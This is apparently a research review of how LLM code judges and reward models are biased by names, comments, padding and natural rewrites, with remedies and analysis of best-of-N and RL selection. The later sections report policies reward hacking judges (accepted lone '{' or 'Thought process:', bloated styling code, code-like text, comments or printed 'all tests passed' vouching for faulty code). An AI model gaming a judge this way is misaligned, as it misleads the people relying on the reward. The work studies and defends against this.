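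### Code without helpful names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Names Disappear* that code carries meaning through its structure, which determines what the program does, and its names, which help a human reader understand what it is for. In one of their examples, GPT-4o recognised a Python class as a Minesweeper game. After they replaced the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

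Replacing the names in ClassEval, a benchmark of such classes, lowered the score of GPT-4o's class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7. On contest programs, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Contest code already has short names, typically about two characters compared with eight in ClassEval, and its purpose is often clear from the algorithm. Losing the names matters less for a code judge than for a summariser, because the judge's prompt already contains the task.

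Output prediction is closer to judging. Le, Pham and colleagues tested four large models on 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, with four kinds of replacement name. Averaging the four models' results gives:

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders (`var1`, `var2`) | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings of similar characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
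| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading (`compute_max` for a sum) | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Look-alike names did the most harm, though they carry no meaning. If these models had relied mainly on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most. The models probably had trouble keeping the variables apart, which is part of tracing the code. This fits a judge that tries to follow the code and makes more mistakes when the text is confusing. The samples are small, so the order of the milder conditions could be chance.

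Some of the loss also came from weaker recall of memorised answers. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the models new inputs and counted how often they answered with the output for the original benchmark input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped the model recall a stored answer, so the score on the original code overstated its ability to trace code. Judges tested on well-known contest problems could benefit from recall in the same way.

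#### People and small models

Smaller models respond differently. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked models of up to 8 billion parameters to predict the outputs of 20 Python and JavaScript functions. An earlier experiment had given 50 computer science undergraduates the same task with the same functions. Some versions of the functions used *control-flow flattening*, which cuts a program into blocks and adds a dispatcher to run them in the right order.

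| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | All students | Most experienced students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 64.2% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| Flattened | 57.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Flattened, meaningless names | 56.2% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 37.5% |

The two strongest models lost almost no accuracy when the names became meaningless, so they could trace the code without help from the names, but they lost 11 or 12 points when the names became misleading. Most of the larger model's loss was in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python. There were only ten functions per language, so a few awkward ones could account for the larger drop in JavaScript.

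The most experienced students did best with misleading names, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that experts rely more on structure. The percentages are consistent with only 27 answers for that group and condition, so the rise from 40.5% could easily be due to chance.

Less direct evidence also suggests that some models trace the code. Functions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the four models with reasoning training, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. The other three models showed almost no correlation. The four models may be working through code in a similar way to people, though a long or intricate function could be hard for several reasons.

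#### Understanding a name and keeping it anyway

A model can also correctly identify what code does and still write something that contradicts it. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted wrong names in two JavaScript programs, obfuscated the code, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make it readable again. One program simulated a graph in which the force pushing nodes apart was named `attraction`. In 15 of 17 runs on this program, the restored code kept at least one wrong name even though a comment described the operation correctly.

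Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run. Asking for a fresh implementation usually removed the name `attraction`, which appeared in one run out of five, compared with all five under the original request. In single tests on readable code, the model corrected such names without special instructions.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. Someone restoring obfuscated code usually wants the original names back, and here the original names were the wrong ones. Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges this reading, and also scored the comments alone, knowing which names were wrong. But the result does show that a correct analysis need not determine the final output. Something similar may have happened when Moon and colleagues' judge reasoned soundly about a faulty program and then called it correct. Testers should therefore check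 a judge's verdict even when its explanation is well reasoned.

### Minified code

No published study appears to give a judge the same correct and faulty programs in ordinary and minified form and report how often it accepts each. In the closest studies, Venkatkrishna and colleagues reported which way choices changed after minifying, but not how many changed. Wu and colleagues minified both programs in each pair, so a penalty that applies equally to both would not show up in their comparison.

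The best clue to how minifying affects judges is that Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter when Moon and colleagues shortened variable names to one character. If other judges react the same way, minifying will make them reject more programs, both correct and faulty. The output-prediction results suggest that judges may also become somewhat worse at telling the two apart, since large models scored 4 to 7 points lower on complex programs with placeholder names. The larger drop was on contest programs, so code that already has short names is not necessarily less affected.

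This guess is based on one older judge and a different task, and it leaves out the effect of removing whitespace. The compact, plain-name and minified rows of the grid would measure each part separately.

### Rewrites that programmers make

Most robustness studies use simple, mechanical edits. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CodeScaler's) tested changes that programmers make in their ordinary work. It tested them on agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. Each agent received a codebase with a known security flaw and had to write an input that would trigger it. The agents could read the code but not build or run it, so they had to work out its behaviour from the text, as a code judge does.

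The idea came from noticing that an agent that found a flaw in one version of a project often missed the same flaw in the version just before or after. In one networking library, a later version differed only by moving two function calls into separate files, but the agent then followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

Zhu and colleagues collected recurring changes from about 2,000 commits in C and C++, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function or replacing nested branches with early exits, and had a language model apply 21 of them to the test codebases. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed the project's tests, gave the same outputs as the original on inputs from 48 hours of automated random testing, and still contained the flaw. For comparison, they used six synthetic edits, including deleting comments, renaming, and adding dead code.

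| Agents | Original | Synthetic edits | Natural edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine combinations of model and agent software | 32.8% | 26.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex | 63.3% | 45.0% | 36.8% |

Natural edits did more harm than synthetic ones for all nine combinations, though two synthetic edits were exceptions. One was renaming, which cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success to 30.0%, below the average for natural edits, partly because some of the new names, chosen by a language model, were misleading.

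Longer or more complicated code explains only part of the harm. Doing four of the edits in reverse, for example by copying a shared function back into the places that call it, also lowered success. The number of changed lines had little to do with the harm. The agents may have partly recognised these public projects, with any substantial edit making recognition harder. Or they may follow familiar routes through code and often start down a wrong one when the layout changes. In 80% of the failed attempts on six tasks examined more closely, the agent submitted an input that didn't work rather than running out of budget. Agents also produced fewer tokens in failed attempts than in successful ones, and quadrupling the budget did not close the gap.

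The evidence comes from few tasks. The success rates on the original code are multiples of 1/30, which suggests ten tasks with three runs each. The significance tests treat the nine combinations of model and software as the sample. Zhu and colleagues also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in their original form, which favours the original versions. To address this, they tested eight randomly chosen tasks, on which the same agent's success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%.

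A manual check found that 5 of 63 rewrites changed how the program handled null values, so natural rewrites are not always equivalent to the original code. Finding a flaw in a large codebase is also harder than judging a short function. Still, the results make it risky to call a judge invariant just because it passed tests with padding and reformatting. Tests of a judge for real patches should include rewrites taken from real commits.

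### Are names fair evidence?

One can make a good case for judges that use names. Names record what the author intended, and many bugs show up as a mismatch between a name and an operation. In the faulty `longest_run`, the name `best` makes it easier to notice that the function never compares the last run with the best so far. Renaming the variable removes that clue, so a judge could lose accuracy even if it never treated tidy names as a sign of quality. Careful names also suggest a careful author, and a judge with limited time to trace the code should use all the evidence it has.

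Bayes' rule shows how much weight this evidence deserves. If tracing errors and naming are independent once we know whether the program is correct, then

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trace}, \text{names})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{trace}, \text{names})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{names} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{names} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

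Suppose half of the programs are correct and the judge gets the right answer 80% of the time when it traces the code. A favourable trace then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 4. If 60% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones have carefully chosen names, seeing such names multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Result of tracing | Names | Chance that the program is correct |
|---|---|---|
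| Favourable | Careful | 86% |
| Favourable | Careless | 73% |
| Unfavourable | Careful | 27% |
| Unfavourable | Careless | 14% |

The names change the judge's confidence, but the verdict always follows the trace. Names could reverse a verdict only if tracing were right less than 60% of the time. Names wouldn't help a judge that traced perfectly, because behaviour alone determines correctness.

Renaming would therefore change a good Bayesian judge's verdict only on programs it can barely trace. If renaming reverses many verdicts on short functions that the model can trace well, the judge is giving names too much weight or isn't tracing at all. To check whether the model can trace the programs whose verdicts changed, a tester can ask it to predict their outputs.

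The defence also assumes that careful names remain more common in correct programs, which stops being true when authors can change form freely. Suppose a model in training learns to give careful names to 95% of its programs, right or wrong. The names now carry no information, so the last factor in the formula should be 1. A judge with fixed weights still multiplies the odds by 1.5, so it will accept any carefully named program whose real chance of being correct is above 40%, when the cutoff should be 50%.

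An author who wants to hide faults can choose names most carefully in the faulty programs, which would mislead a judge that treats careful naming as a sign of correct code. Even when no one is hiding faults, names may be of little use in choosing among several solutions from one model, since the model probably names its variables in much the same way whether or not the solution works.

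## Making verdicts depend less on form

If names and layout should carry little weight, the easiest remedy is to standardise them before giving the program to the judge. More demanding remedies require extra judge runs, a sandbox, access to the model's internals or more training.

### Normalising the input

A normaliser converts every program to one standard form. For Python it can work in this order:

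1. Parse the program and print the syntax tree back as code, which drops comments and standardises the layout. Docstrings survive this step, so delete them separately.
2. Delete functions that nothing calls and variables that nothing reads, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
3. Rename the remaining variables in order of appearance, as `v0`, `v1` and so on.

The padded `longest_run` loses `average` and `size` in step 2 and comes out as:

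```python
def longest_run(v0):
    v1 = 0
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in range(len(v0)):
        if v3 > 0 and v0[v3] == v0[v3 - 1]:
            v2 += 1
        else:
            v2 = 1
        v1 = max(v1, v2)
    return v1
```

The original, renamed and minified versions produce the same text, so a deterministic judge must give them all the same verdict. The faulty version keeps its misplaced line. Renaming before deleting would make the texts differ, because `size` would become `v3` and the loop index would become `v4` instead.

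Structural differences survive. A version with a `while` loop stays a different text, and merely swapping the lines `best = 0` and `current = 0` exchanges the names `v1` and `v2` throughout. So does dead code that the normaliser can't recognise as dead:

```python
    if len(items) * (len(items) + 1) % 2 == 1:
        return 0
```

One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so this `return` never runs, but a tool would need that fact to delete it. No tool can find all unreachable code in arbitrary programs. Deleting every line that the tests never reach would remove this `return`, but it would also remove any code for rare inputs that the tests miss, including the bugs in that code.

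Deleting too much code is worse than deleting too little, because it can change what the program does. The line `mean = sum(items) / len(items)` makes `longest_run` crash on an empty list, even though `mean` is never used. A normaliser that removes the line fixes the bug, and the judge will then correctly accept the normalised program even though the submitted one is faulty. A cautious normaliser deletes an unused assignment only if computing the value can't fail, but then it also keeps `size = len(items)`, since `len` fails on some inputs. Normalised programs therefore need the same behaviour checks as any other rewrite.

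Stripping comments is the safest part and probably the most useful. Moon and colleagues started from programs without comments, so stripping restores the original text of each commented variant and removes the 15-point average effect of false descriptions. It also seems to do little harm, since Jiang and colleagues' judges lost one point of accuracy on average without the original comments. But stripping comments doesn't remove claims in strings, such as an error message that describes the function as verified.

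Renaming has a bigger drawback, because it discards names such as `best` that can help a reader spot a bug. Placeholder names also lowered large models' accuracy at predicting outputs by 4 to 7 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash was stricter with one-letter placeholders and more lenient with longer ones, so the user has to reset the verdict threshold after renaming. Renaming makes most sense when there is an incentive to write code that suits the judge, as there is when a model is being trained.

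Static analysis can also select which programs the model reads. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) had three 2024 models look for seven algorithms, such as binary search, in real Java projects. Screening out unlikely methods first with simple structural patterns removed 72% to 97.5% of the model calls and raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, by up to 12 points. Only about 1.4% of the methods contained the algorithm in question, so there were many false alarms to prevent. A judge has less to gain when half its candidates are correct. A filter that requires a loop would also reject a correct recursive solution, so the verdict would still depend on form.

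### Judging several variants

A user who doesn't want to lose the names can have the judge read the program in several forms and combine the verdicts. Suppose the evidence that the judge finds in variant $k$ of program $i$ is

$$e_{ik} = s_i + b + u_{ik},$$

where $s_i$ comes from what the program does, $b$ is a bias common to all the variants, and $u_{ik}$ is scatter that differs between them. If the scatter has variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between variants, the average over $K$ variants is

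$$\bar e_i = s_i + b + \bar u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar u_i) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five variants cut the variance by 40%, and no number of variants can cut it by more than half. Adding variants does not change the bias $b$. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash is lenient towards long random names, so five copies with different sets of such names would all benefit, and averaging would not remove the effect.

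Majority voting has the same limit. If each reading is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. But some programs are hard for the judge in every form. If each reading of these is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting then makes the judge more consistent but less accurate on those programs.

Averaging over enough random renamings makes the result independent of the original names, because the new names are drawn from the same distribution whatever names the programmer chose. This discards the original names as completely as normalising does, but takes several times as much compute. If the original program is included as one of five readings, its names keep a fifth of their influence. A stricter rule accepts a program only if every variant passes. This makes the judge harder to fool, but a judge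 that accepts a correct program 95% of the time on each reading would accept it on all five independent readings only 77% of the time.

### Asking for test cases first

Another option is to change the prompt so that the judge has to reason about behaviour. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on their Python programs. In the first call, the model received only the task and wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output. In the second, it received the task, the code and those test cases, and reasoned through them to a verdict. Neither call ran the code, so the model had to predict the program's outputs as well as the expected ones.

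The mean deviation across the six changes fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct code and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect code. Mean accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge became stricter, accepting 63.8% of correct programs (down from 79.7%) and rejecting 69.7% of incorrect ones (up from 63.5%). It probably also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, since $d'$ fell from 1.18 to 0.87.

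Since the starting point moved, shifts in percentage points are hard to compare between the two prompts. Shifts in the threshold $c$, calculated from the published rates, are fairer (a positive shift means stricter):

| Change to the code | Direct prompt | After writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| False description | +0.36 | +0.10 |
| Beginner author | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Expert author | −0.07 | −0.06 |
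| "correct code" | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Long random names | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| One unused function | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Most of the benefit comes from weakening the effect of comments that make the judge stricter. That makes sense for false descriptions, because the model writes its tests before reading the comment and so already has its own account of the task. The effects of renaming and padding changed little relative to the sampling error. On correct code they grew slightly, from 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points for renaming and from 1.9 to 4.0 for padding.

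The lost accuracy may come from mistakes in the imagined tests. If each of three tests had a 7% chance of a wrong expected answer or a tracing error, about a fifth of correct programs would fail at least one, enough to lower the acceptance rate from 80% to 64%. This result comes from one older model, and a stronger one would make fewer such mistakes. But stripping comments completely removes the effect of a false description and lowers accuracy by only about a point, so I don't see a reason to use this prompt to counter misleading comments.

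### Showing the judge real output

According to *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026), evidence meant to separate two programs must be independent of the answer under review and must differ between the candidates.

MARCH is a framework in which one agent forms an opinion of a solution, another turns the opinion into checkable claims, and a third checks the claims using only the task and the solution, without reading the opinion. On *CodeJudgeBench*, with Qwen3 models as the judge, the framework chose the correct solution in 20.7% of comparisons, while the same models asked directly chose it in 73.4%. Most of the framework's failures were ties. It asked the same questions about both solutions in 76.6% of comparisons, and the checker agreed with 80.7% of the claims it received. Excluding the comparisons with identical questions, the framework's accuracy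 was 36.9%, still far below that of the direct verdict.

Real output can satisfy both conditions if the input is well chosen. The correct and faulty versions of `longest_run` both return 2 on `[2, 2, 1]`, so that input doesn't distinguish them, but on `[1, 2, 2]` they return 2 and 1 respectively. The judge then only has to find the length of the longest run in `[1, 2, 2]`. It can do that without reading either program, so neither program's form can affect its answer. This works only where someone can run the code and find an input on which the candidates' outputs differ.

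The more common method is to leave the code in the prompt and add the results of running it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* did this with the examples printed in each task, listing the value returned, the value expected and whether they matched. False rejections fell by a net 1.5 points, as 96 rejections of correct programs became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. On buggy programs, 22 acceptances became rejections and 5 rejections became acceptances. With corrected labels, false rejections fell by 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

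Running the code gave only a small improvement. The programs were short, and the reviewers could probably work out most of the examples themselves. The wording of the request mattered more than the results. The same reviewers wrongly rejected 14.4% of correct programs when they had the results but also had to explain and propose a fix, compared with 10.6% when they had no results and gave only a verdict.

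Giving judges fuller evidence may help more. The study cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) that replaced unchecked evidence about patches with official test results. Five of six reviewers then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. The study also cites Zhan and colleagues (2026), who found that simply telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect.

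None of these comparisons used rewritten code, so the benefit for invariance has to be inferred. Rewrites that preserve behaviour produce the same output, so the output adds the same evidence to every form. That evidence can't cancel a bonus for form, but it can make the bonus change fewer verdicts. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding eight unused functions to only the wrong program cuts the estimated share of pairs ranked correctly from 80% to 70%. If test results raised its $d'$ from 1.18 to 3 and the bonus for padding stayed at 0.43, the same padding would cut the share only from 98% to 97%.

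The output in the judge's prompt should be return values that the sandbox records. If the prompt includes whatever the program prints, a program can print "all tests passed", which raises the same problem as a comment that vouches for the code.

#### One decision with and without tool output

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) compared verifiers that received tool output with verifiers that didn't, but only on a single decision. A coding agent was fixing a function that misidentified some repository addresses, and each verifier chose the agent's next action from five candidates.

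| Verifier | Choice | Problem with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions only | Edit A | Treats malformed addresses as valid |
| Actions and their output | Edit B | Rejects valid GitHub addresses that lack `.git` |
| Actions, their output and a checklist | Re-run the reported cases | None, according to the reference choice |

The verifier with tool output scored edit B at 0.89, although the agent had already displayed a test that edit B would break. An action's output reflects only the code that the action runs, and overwriting a file runs none. One case can't show which verifier is better in general, and the reference choice is debatable because the agent had already reproduced the bug. The verifiers were also judging actions, and a sensible next step need not be a finished program. I take this case only as an illustration of how tool output can fail to help.

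### Steering attention

If the judge's weights are available, a user can change how much different parts of a program influence it without retraining it. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes one method, CodeSteer. In a language model, *attention* determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one the model generates. CodeSteer shifts that attention towards the parts of the program that affect its output.

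It finds those parts by static slicing. It collects everything the inputs can influence and everything that can influence the output, and keeps the overlap, together with the conditions that control it. In the padded `longest_run`, neither `average` nor `size` can affect the return value, so both fall outside the slice. Each token $k$ gets a weight $p_k$ from the slice, and while the model writes its answer, its attention $A(k)$ becomes

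$$\tilde A(k) = \frac{A(k)\,(p_k+\varepsilon)^\beta}{\sum_j A(j)\,(p_j+\varepsilon)^\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $\varepsilon$ keeps irrelevant tokens from vanishing. CodeSteer applies this only in late layers, to about a quarter of the attention heads there.

The test was to say whether statements about a Java program's output were true or false. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B:

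| Benchmark | Rewrite | Original code | Rewritten | Rewritten, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | Renamed | 76.5% | 40.2% | 78.3% |
| HumanEval-X | Dead code | 76.5% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| CruxEval-X | Renamed | 83.1% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| CruxEval-X | Dead code | 83.1% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

The 40.2% accuracy after renaming is striking but suspicious, because random guessing would get about half of true-or-false questions right. Renaming must have done something other than make the programs hard to follow. Perhaps the model favoured one answer or often gave none, and steering corrected that. The dead-code results don't have this problem and still show a clear recovery. Across four models and both benchmarks, steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the accuracy lost to four kinds of rewrite. Prompting the model to focus on the same tokens generally worked less well.

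Steering is attractive for a judge because it keeps the names in the text, but it is subject to the limits of static analysis. The slicing tool succeeded on only 152 of 820 longer contest programs. A slice can show which lines of a faulty program affect the answer, but not what its author forgot to write. Gains in output prediction may not carry over to verdicts.

### Training on rewritten code

The most expensive remedy is to train the model on programs in many forms, which can be done during pretraining. *ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ObscuraX, a dataset of about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated source files in seven languages. The obfuscator replaces up to 90% of a file's names with labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0`. Models with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned to translate between the two forms in both directions while training on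 a corpus of 272 billion tokens that included these pairs. They did better on tests of code understanding and code writing than ordinarily pretrained models, and better than models trained with an earlier method, which taught them only to recover the missing names.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *SemRep (2026)* trained a code-editing model on behaviour-preserving rewrites and measured consistency, the share of samples whose test outcomes stayed the same after a rewrite. The model's consistency was 6.7% better than the baseline's. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations (2026)* used such rewrites to pretrain models that classify programs and detect duplicates. The models became more robust, and their accuracy on ordinary code held steady or improved. The paper also criticises an earlier method whose rewrites could change behaviour or break the syntax, which would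 teach a model to treat different programs as the same.

These models write, edit or classify code, but understanding code better doesn't necessarily make a model a fairer judge. A reward model built on one of them can still learn a bonus for docstrings if its own training pairs favour them. The direct fix is to rewrite those pairs. In the earlier docstring example, the best bonus was $\ln(36/16) \approx 0.81$ points. If the developer makes two versions of every program, one with a docstring and one without, and pairs the right and wrong programs in all four combinations, a docstring appears on only the wrong program as often as on only the right one. The best bonus is then $\ln 1 = 0$. The copies need no new labels, because adding or removing a docstring doesn't change the test results.

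A developer can also penalise unequal scores directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(c^+) - r(c^-)\big) + \gamma\,\big(r(c) - r(T(c))\big)^2,$$

where $T(c)$ is a rewritten copy of either program. The second term alone has a trivial solution, which is to give every program the same score, so a large $\gamma$ can flatten the difference between right and wrong as well. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on a similar principle, with paraphrases of ordinary text in place of rewritten programs, and it became more robust to other kinds of edit too.

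I expect crossed pairs to work better than the penalty for code, because every pair requires the model to distinguish correct code from incorrect code. With either method, the judge learns to ignore only the kinds of change in its training data. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues found that programmers' ordinary restructurings confused agents more than mechanical edits did, so training on renaming and padding alone may not fix the larger weakness. Because of this limit, it is worth combining rewritten code with longer reasoning and training on wrong answers, which helped verifiers resist false claims.

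### Checking what a remedy costs

A fall in the flip rate isn't enough to show that a remedy worked. In the earlier invented example, the judge has a $d'$ of 1.72, and renaming the variables moves its threshold by 0.44, which flips 12% of its verdicts. Suppose a remedy makes this judge nearly useless, so strict that it accepts only 5% of correct programs. The same shift of 0.44 then flips about 3% of verdicts because hardly any programs lie near the threshold, even though form influences the judge as much as before.

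The tester should run the same correct and faulty programs in each form before and after each remedy, then compare the shift in threshold between forms, $d'$ within each form, and how often a correct program in a plain form ranks above a faulty one in a favoured form. If the remedy moved the overall threshold, the tester should reset it on separate labelled programs before comparing accuracy. The test should include at least one kind of rewrite that was not used to develop the remedy, because a normaliser will always pass a test made up only of edits it undoes.

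The tester also has to decide in advance how large a loss of discrimination is acceptable, and then use enough programs to detect a loss of that size. With 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs, $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.14, so two independent measurements can't rule out a loss smaller than about 0.3. The test-writing prompt seems to have lowered $d'$ by roughly that much. Reusing the same programs for both measurements reduces the uncertainty, but detecting a loss of 0.1 will probably still take thousands of programs.

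Remedies also overlap, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains. Once a normaliser has given every renamed copy the same names, the copies are identical, and voting over them reduces only the judge's own randomness.

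## Combining tests and judges when selecting or training on code

Even after these remedies, a judge will probably still favour some forms a little. If it only grades programs that someone else chose, this small bias causes a few errors. The bias matters more in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, which optimise for high scores and so select or reinforce whatever the judge overrates.

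### How selection magnifies a small bias

In this invented example, a model writes solutions to `longest_run` and a judge scores them:

| Kind of solution | Share of solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 50% | 2 |
| Wrong, plain | 48% | 0 |
| Wrong, with a long, confident docstring | 2% | 3 |

The judge ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one 96% of the time, but best-of-N selection picks a wrong solution with a docstring whenever the list contains one. It picks a correct solution only if the list has at least one correct solution and no wrong solution with a docstring, which has probability $0.98^N - 0.48^N$.

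| Solutions generated | Chance that the pick is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

The first few extra solutions help because they make the list more likely to contain a correct one. After about five, the list almost certainly contains one, and further solutions mostly increase the chance that one has a docstring that makes its code look better than it is.

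The harm depends on which solutions have the form that raises scores. If every solution had the docstring, all the scores would rise by three points and the picks would stay the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about any constant scoring error. If 1% of all solutions were correct and had the docstring, and another 1% were wrong and had it, accuracy would peak at 93% with six solutions and dip to 75% at around 69. It would then climb towards 100%, because a very long list nearly always includes a correct solution with the docstring. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. A user therefore can't assume they know in advance how adding solutions will affect accuracy.

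*SWE-RM* tested real judges that chose among up to 32 attempts at each software task. As the number of attempts grew, judges trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better, but the choices of those trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse. The paper attributes this decline to longer lists containing more attempts unlike the training data, since a single wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice. The experiment does not show whether unfamiliar form or unfamiliar mistakes misled the judges.

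### How training magnifies it further

Unlike best-of-N, which only selects from code the model already writes, reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so a form that the judge overrates can go from rare to common.

The training method described earlier standardises rewards within each group of answers to the same problem. Suppose a model being trained (the *policy*) writes eight wrong programs. Tests give them all zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. A reward model might give seven of them 1.0 and the eighth 1.1 because of its docstring. After standardisation, the eighth gets about +2.5 and the others about −0.35. These values would be the same whether the docstring added 0.001 points or 10. A policy could therefore learn a judge's preferences about docstrings mainly from problems it can't solve.

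Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaws a policy exploits first. They trained a small model on maths problems with language-model judges as the only reward. Some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the product of these two rates and the number of answers per training step.

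In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them. The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

The same calculation can help someone auditing a code judge decide which weakness to fix first. Suppose each training step has 256 programs, all of them wrong. If 2% contain a comment vouching for the code, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the comment leads to about three undeserved rewards per step. A form that appears in only 0.1% of the programs but is accepted 90% of the time leads to about 0.2. The comment is therefore the more urgent problem, even though the judge is more easily fooled by the other form.

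These results come from maths, and the model almost never produced the patterns until Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. They also found that blocking one loophole may not help for long. When they blocked the previously dominant pattern in two runs, another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Similarly, a policy could still learn to use padding if comments were stripped.

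Two papers give more direct evidence that policies learn to write code in forms that judges favour. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages. When the judge assessed source code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer styling code and scripts. This did not happen with a judge that operated the page in a live browser, and the model trained with that judge also did better on test tasks. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code-like text into its actions, which made the judge accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this behaviour.

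A judge that works well for best-of-N may still fail in training, because best-of-N uses only the top-scoring attempt while training uses every score. *SWE-RM* compared two judges that improved best-of-N results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The judge that led to the collapse often gave failed attempts high scores and successful ones low scores, and its area under the curve was 0.095 lower.

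### CodeScaler as a replacement for tests

Despite these risks, Zhu and colleagues successfully trained policies using CodeScaler without test results. CodeScaler's preference pairs came from a training run that used tests as the reward and lasted 250 steps, with eight solutions per problem. They discarded the first 100 steps and made 52,574 pairs from the rest. They then added pairs in which the rejected code solves a different problem, to stop a policy from earning rewards with good but irrelevant code.

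Code with a syntax error fails when a sandbox runs it, but a reward model used in place of tests may still give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept a response only if it contains a single code block that a parser can read, and replace any other response with an empty string.

They also reshape the score. Raw scores can be negative, so a reward of zero for invalid code could beat a valid program that scored −2. For valid code the reward is instead

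$$R = \ln(1 + e^{r}),$$

which is always positive, while invalid code gets zero. A score of −2 becomes 0.13, and a score of 3 becomes 3.05.

These measures prevent rewards for code that doesn't parse, but they don't remove a bias towards form. A faulty `longest_run` that is described as correct in a comment still parses, so a biased judge could still reward it.

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with test-based rewards on three collections of problems. They graded solutions by running the code, and each figure is the average percentage correct over four benchmarks.

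| Policy | Training problems | Before training | Trained on test rewards | Trained on CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DeepCoder (reliable tests) | 25.0 | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| 8B | KodCode (synthetic) | 25.0 | 33.5 | 35.3 |
| 8B | rStarCoder (synthetic) | 25.0 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| 14B | DeepCoder (reliable tests) | 31.8 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| 14B | KodCode (synthetic) | 31.8 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| 14B | rStarCoder (synthetic) | 31.8 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

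CodeScaler did better in all six comparisons. The smallest gap, 0.6 points, could easily be chance, but the 4.2-point gap for the larger policy on DeepCoder is less likely to be. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the finer-grained reward, which can still rank solutions when they all fail. A bonus for form also has the most influence in groups where every solution fails.

Other reward models did worse than tests. With Skywork's general-purpose model as the reward, the 8B policy scored 29.3 on DeepCoder. Adding the parsing check and the reshaped reward raised the score to about 32.0, and switching to CodeScaler raised it to 38.6, so most of the improvement came from the better reward model.

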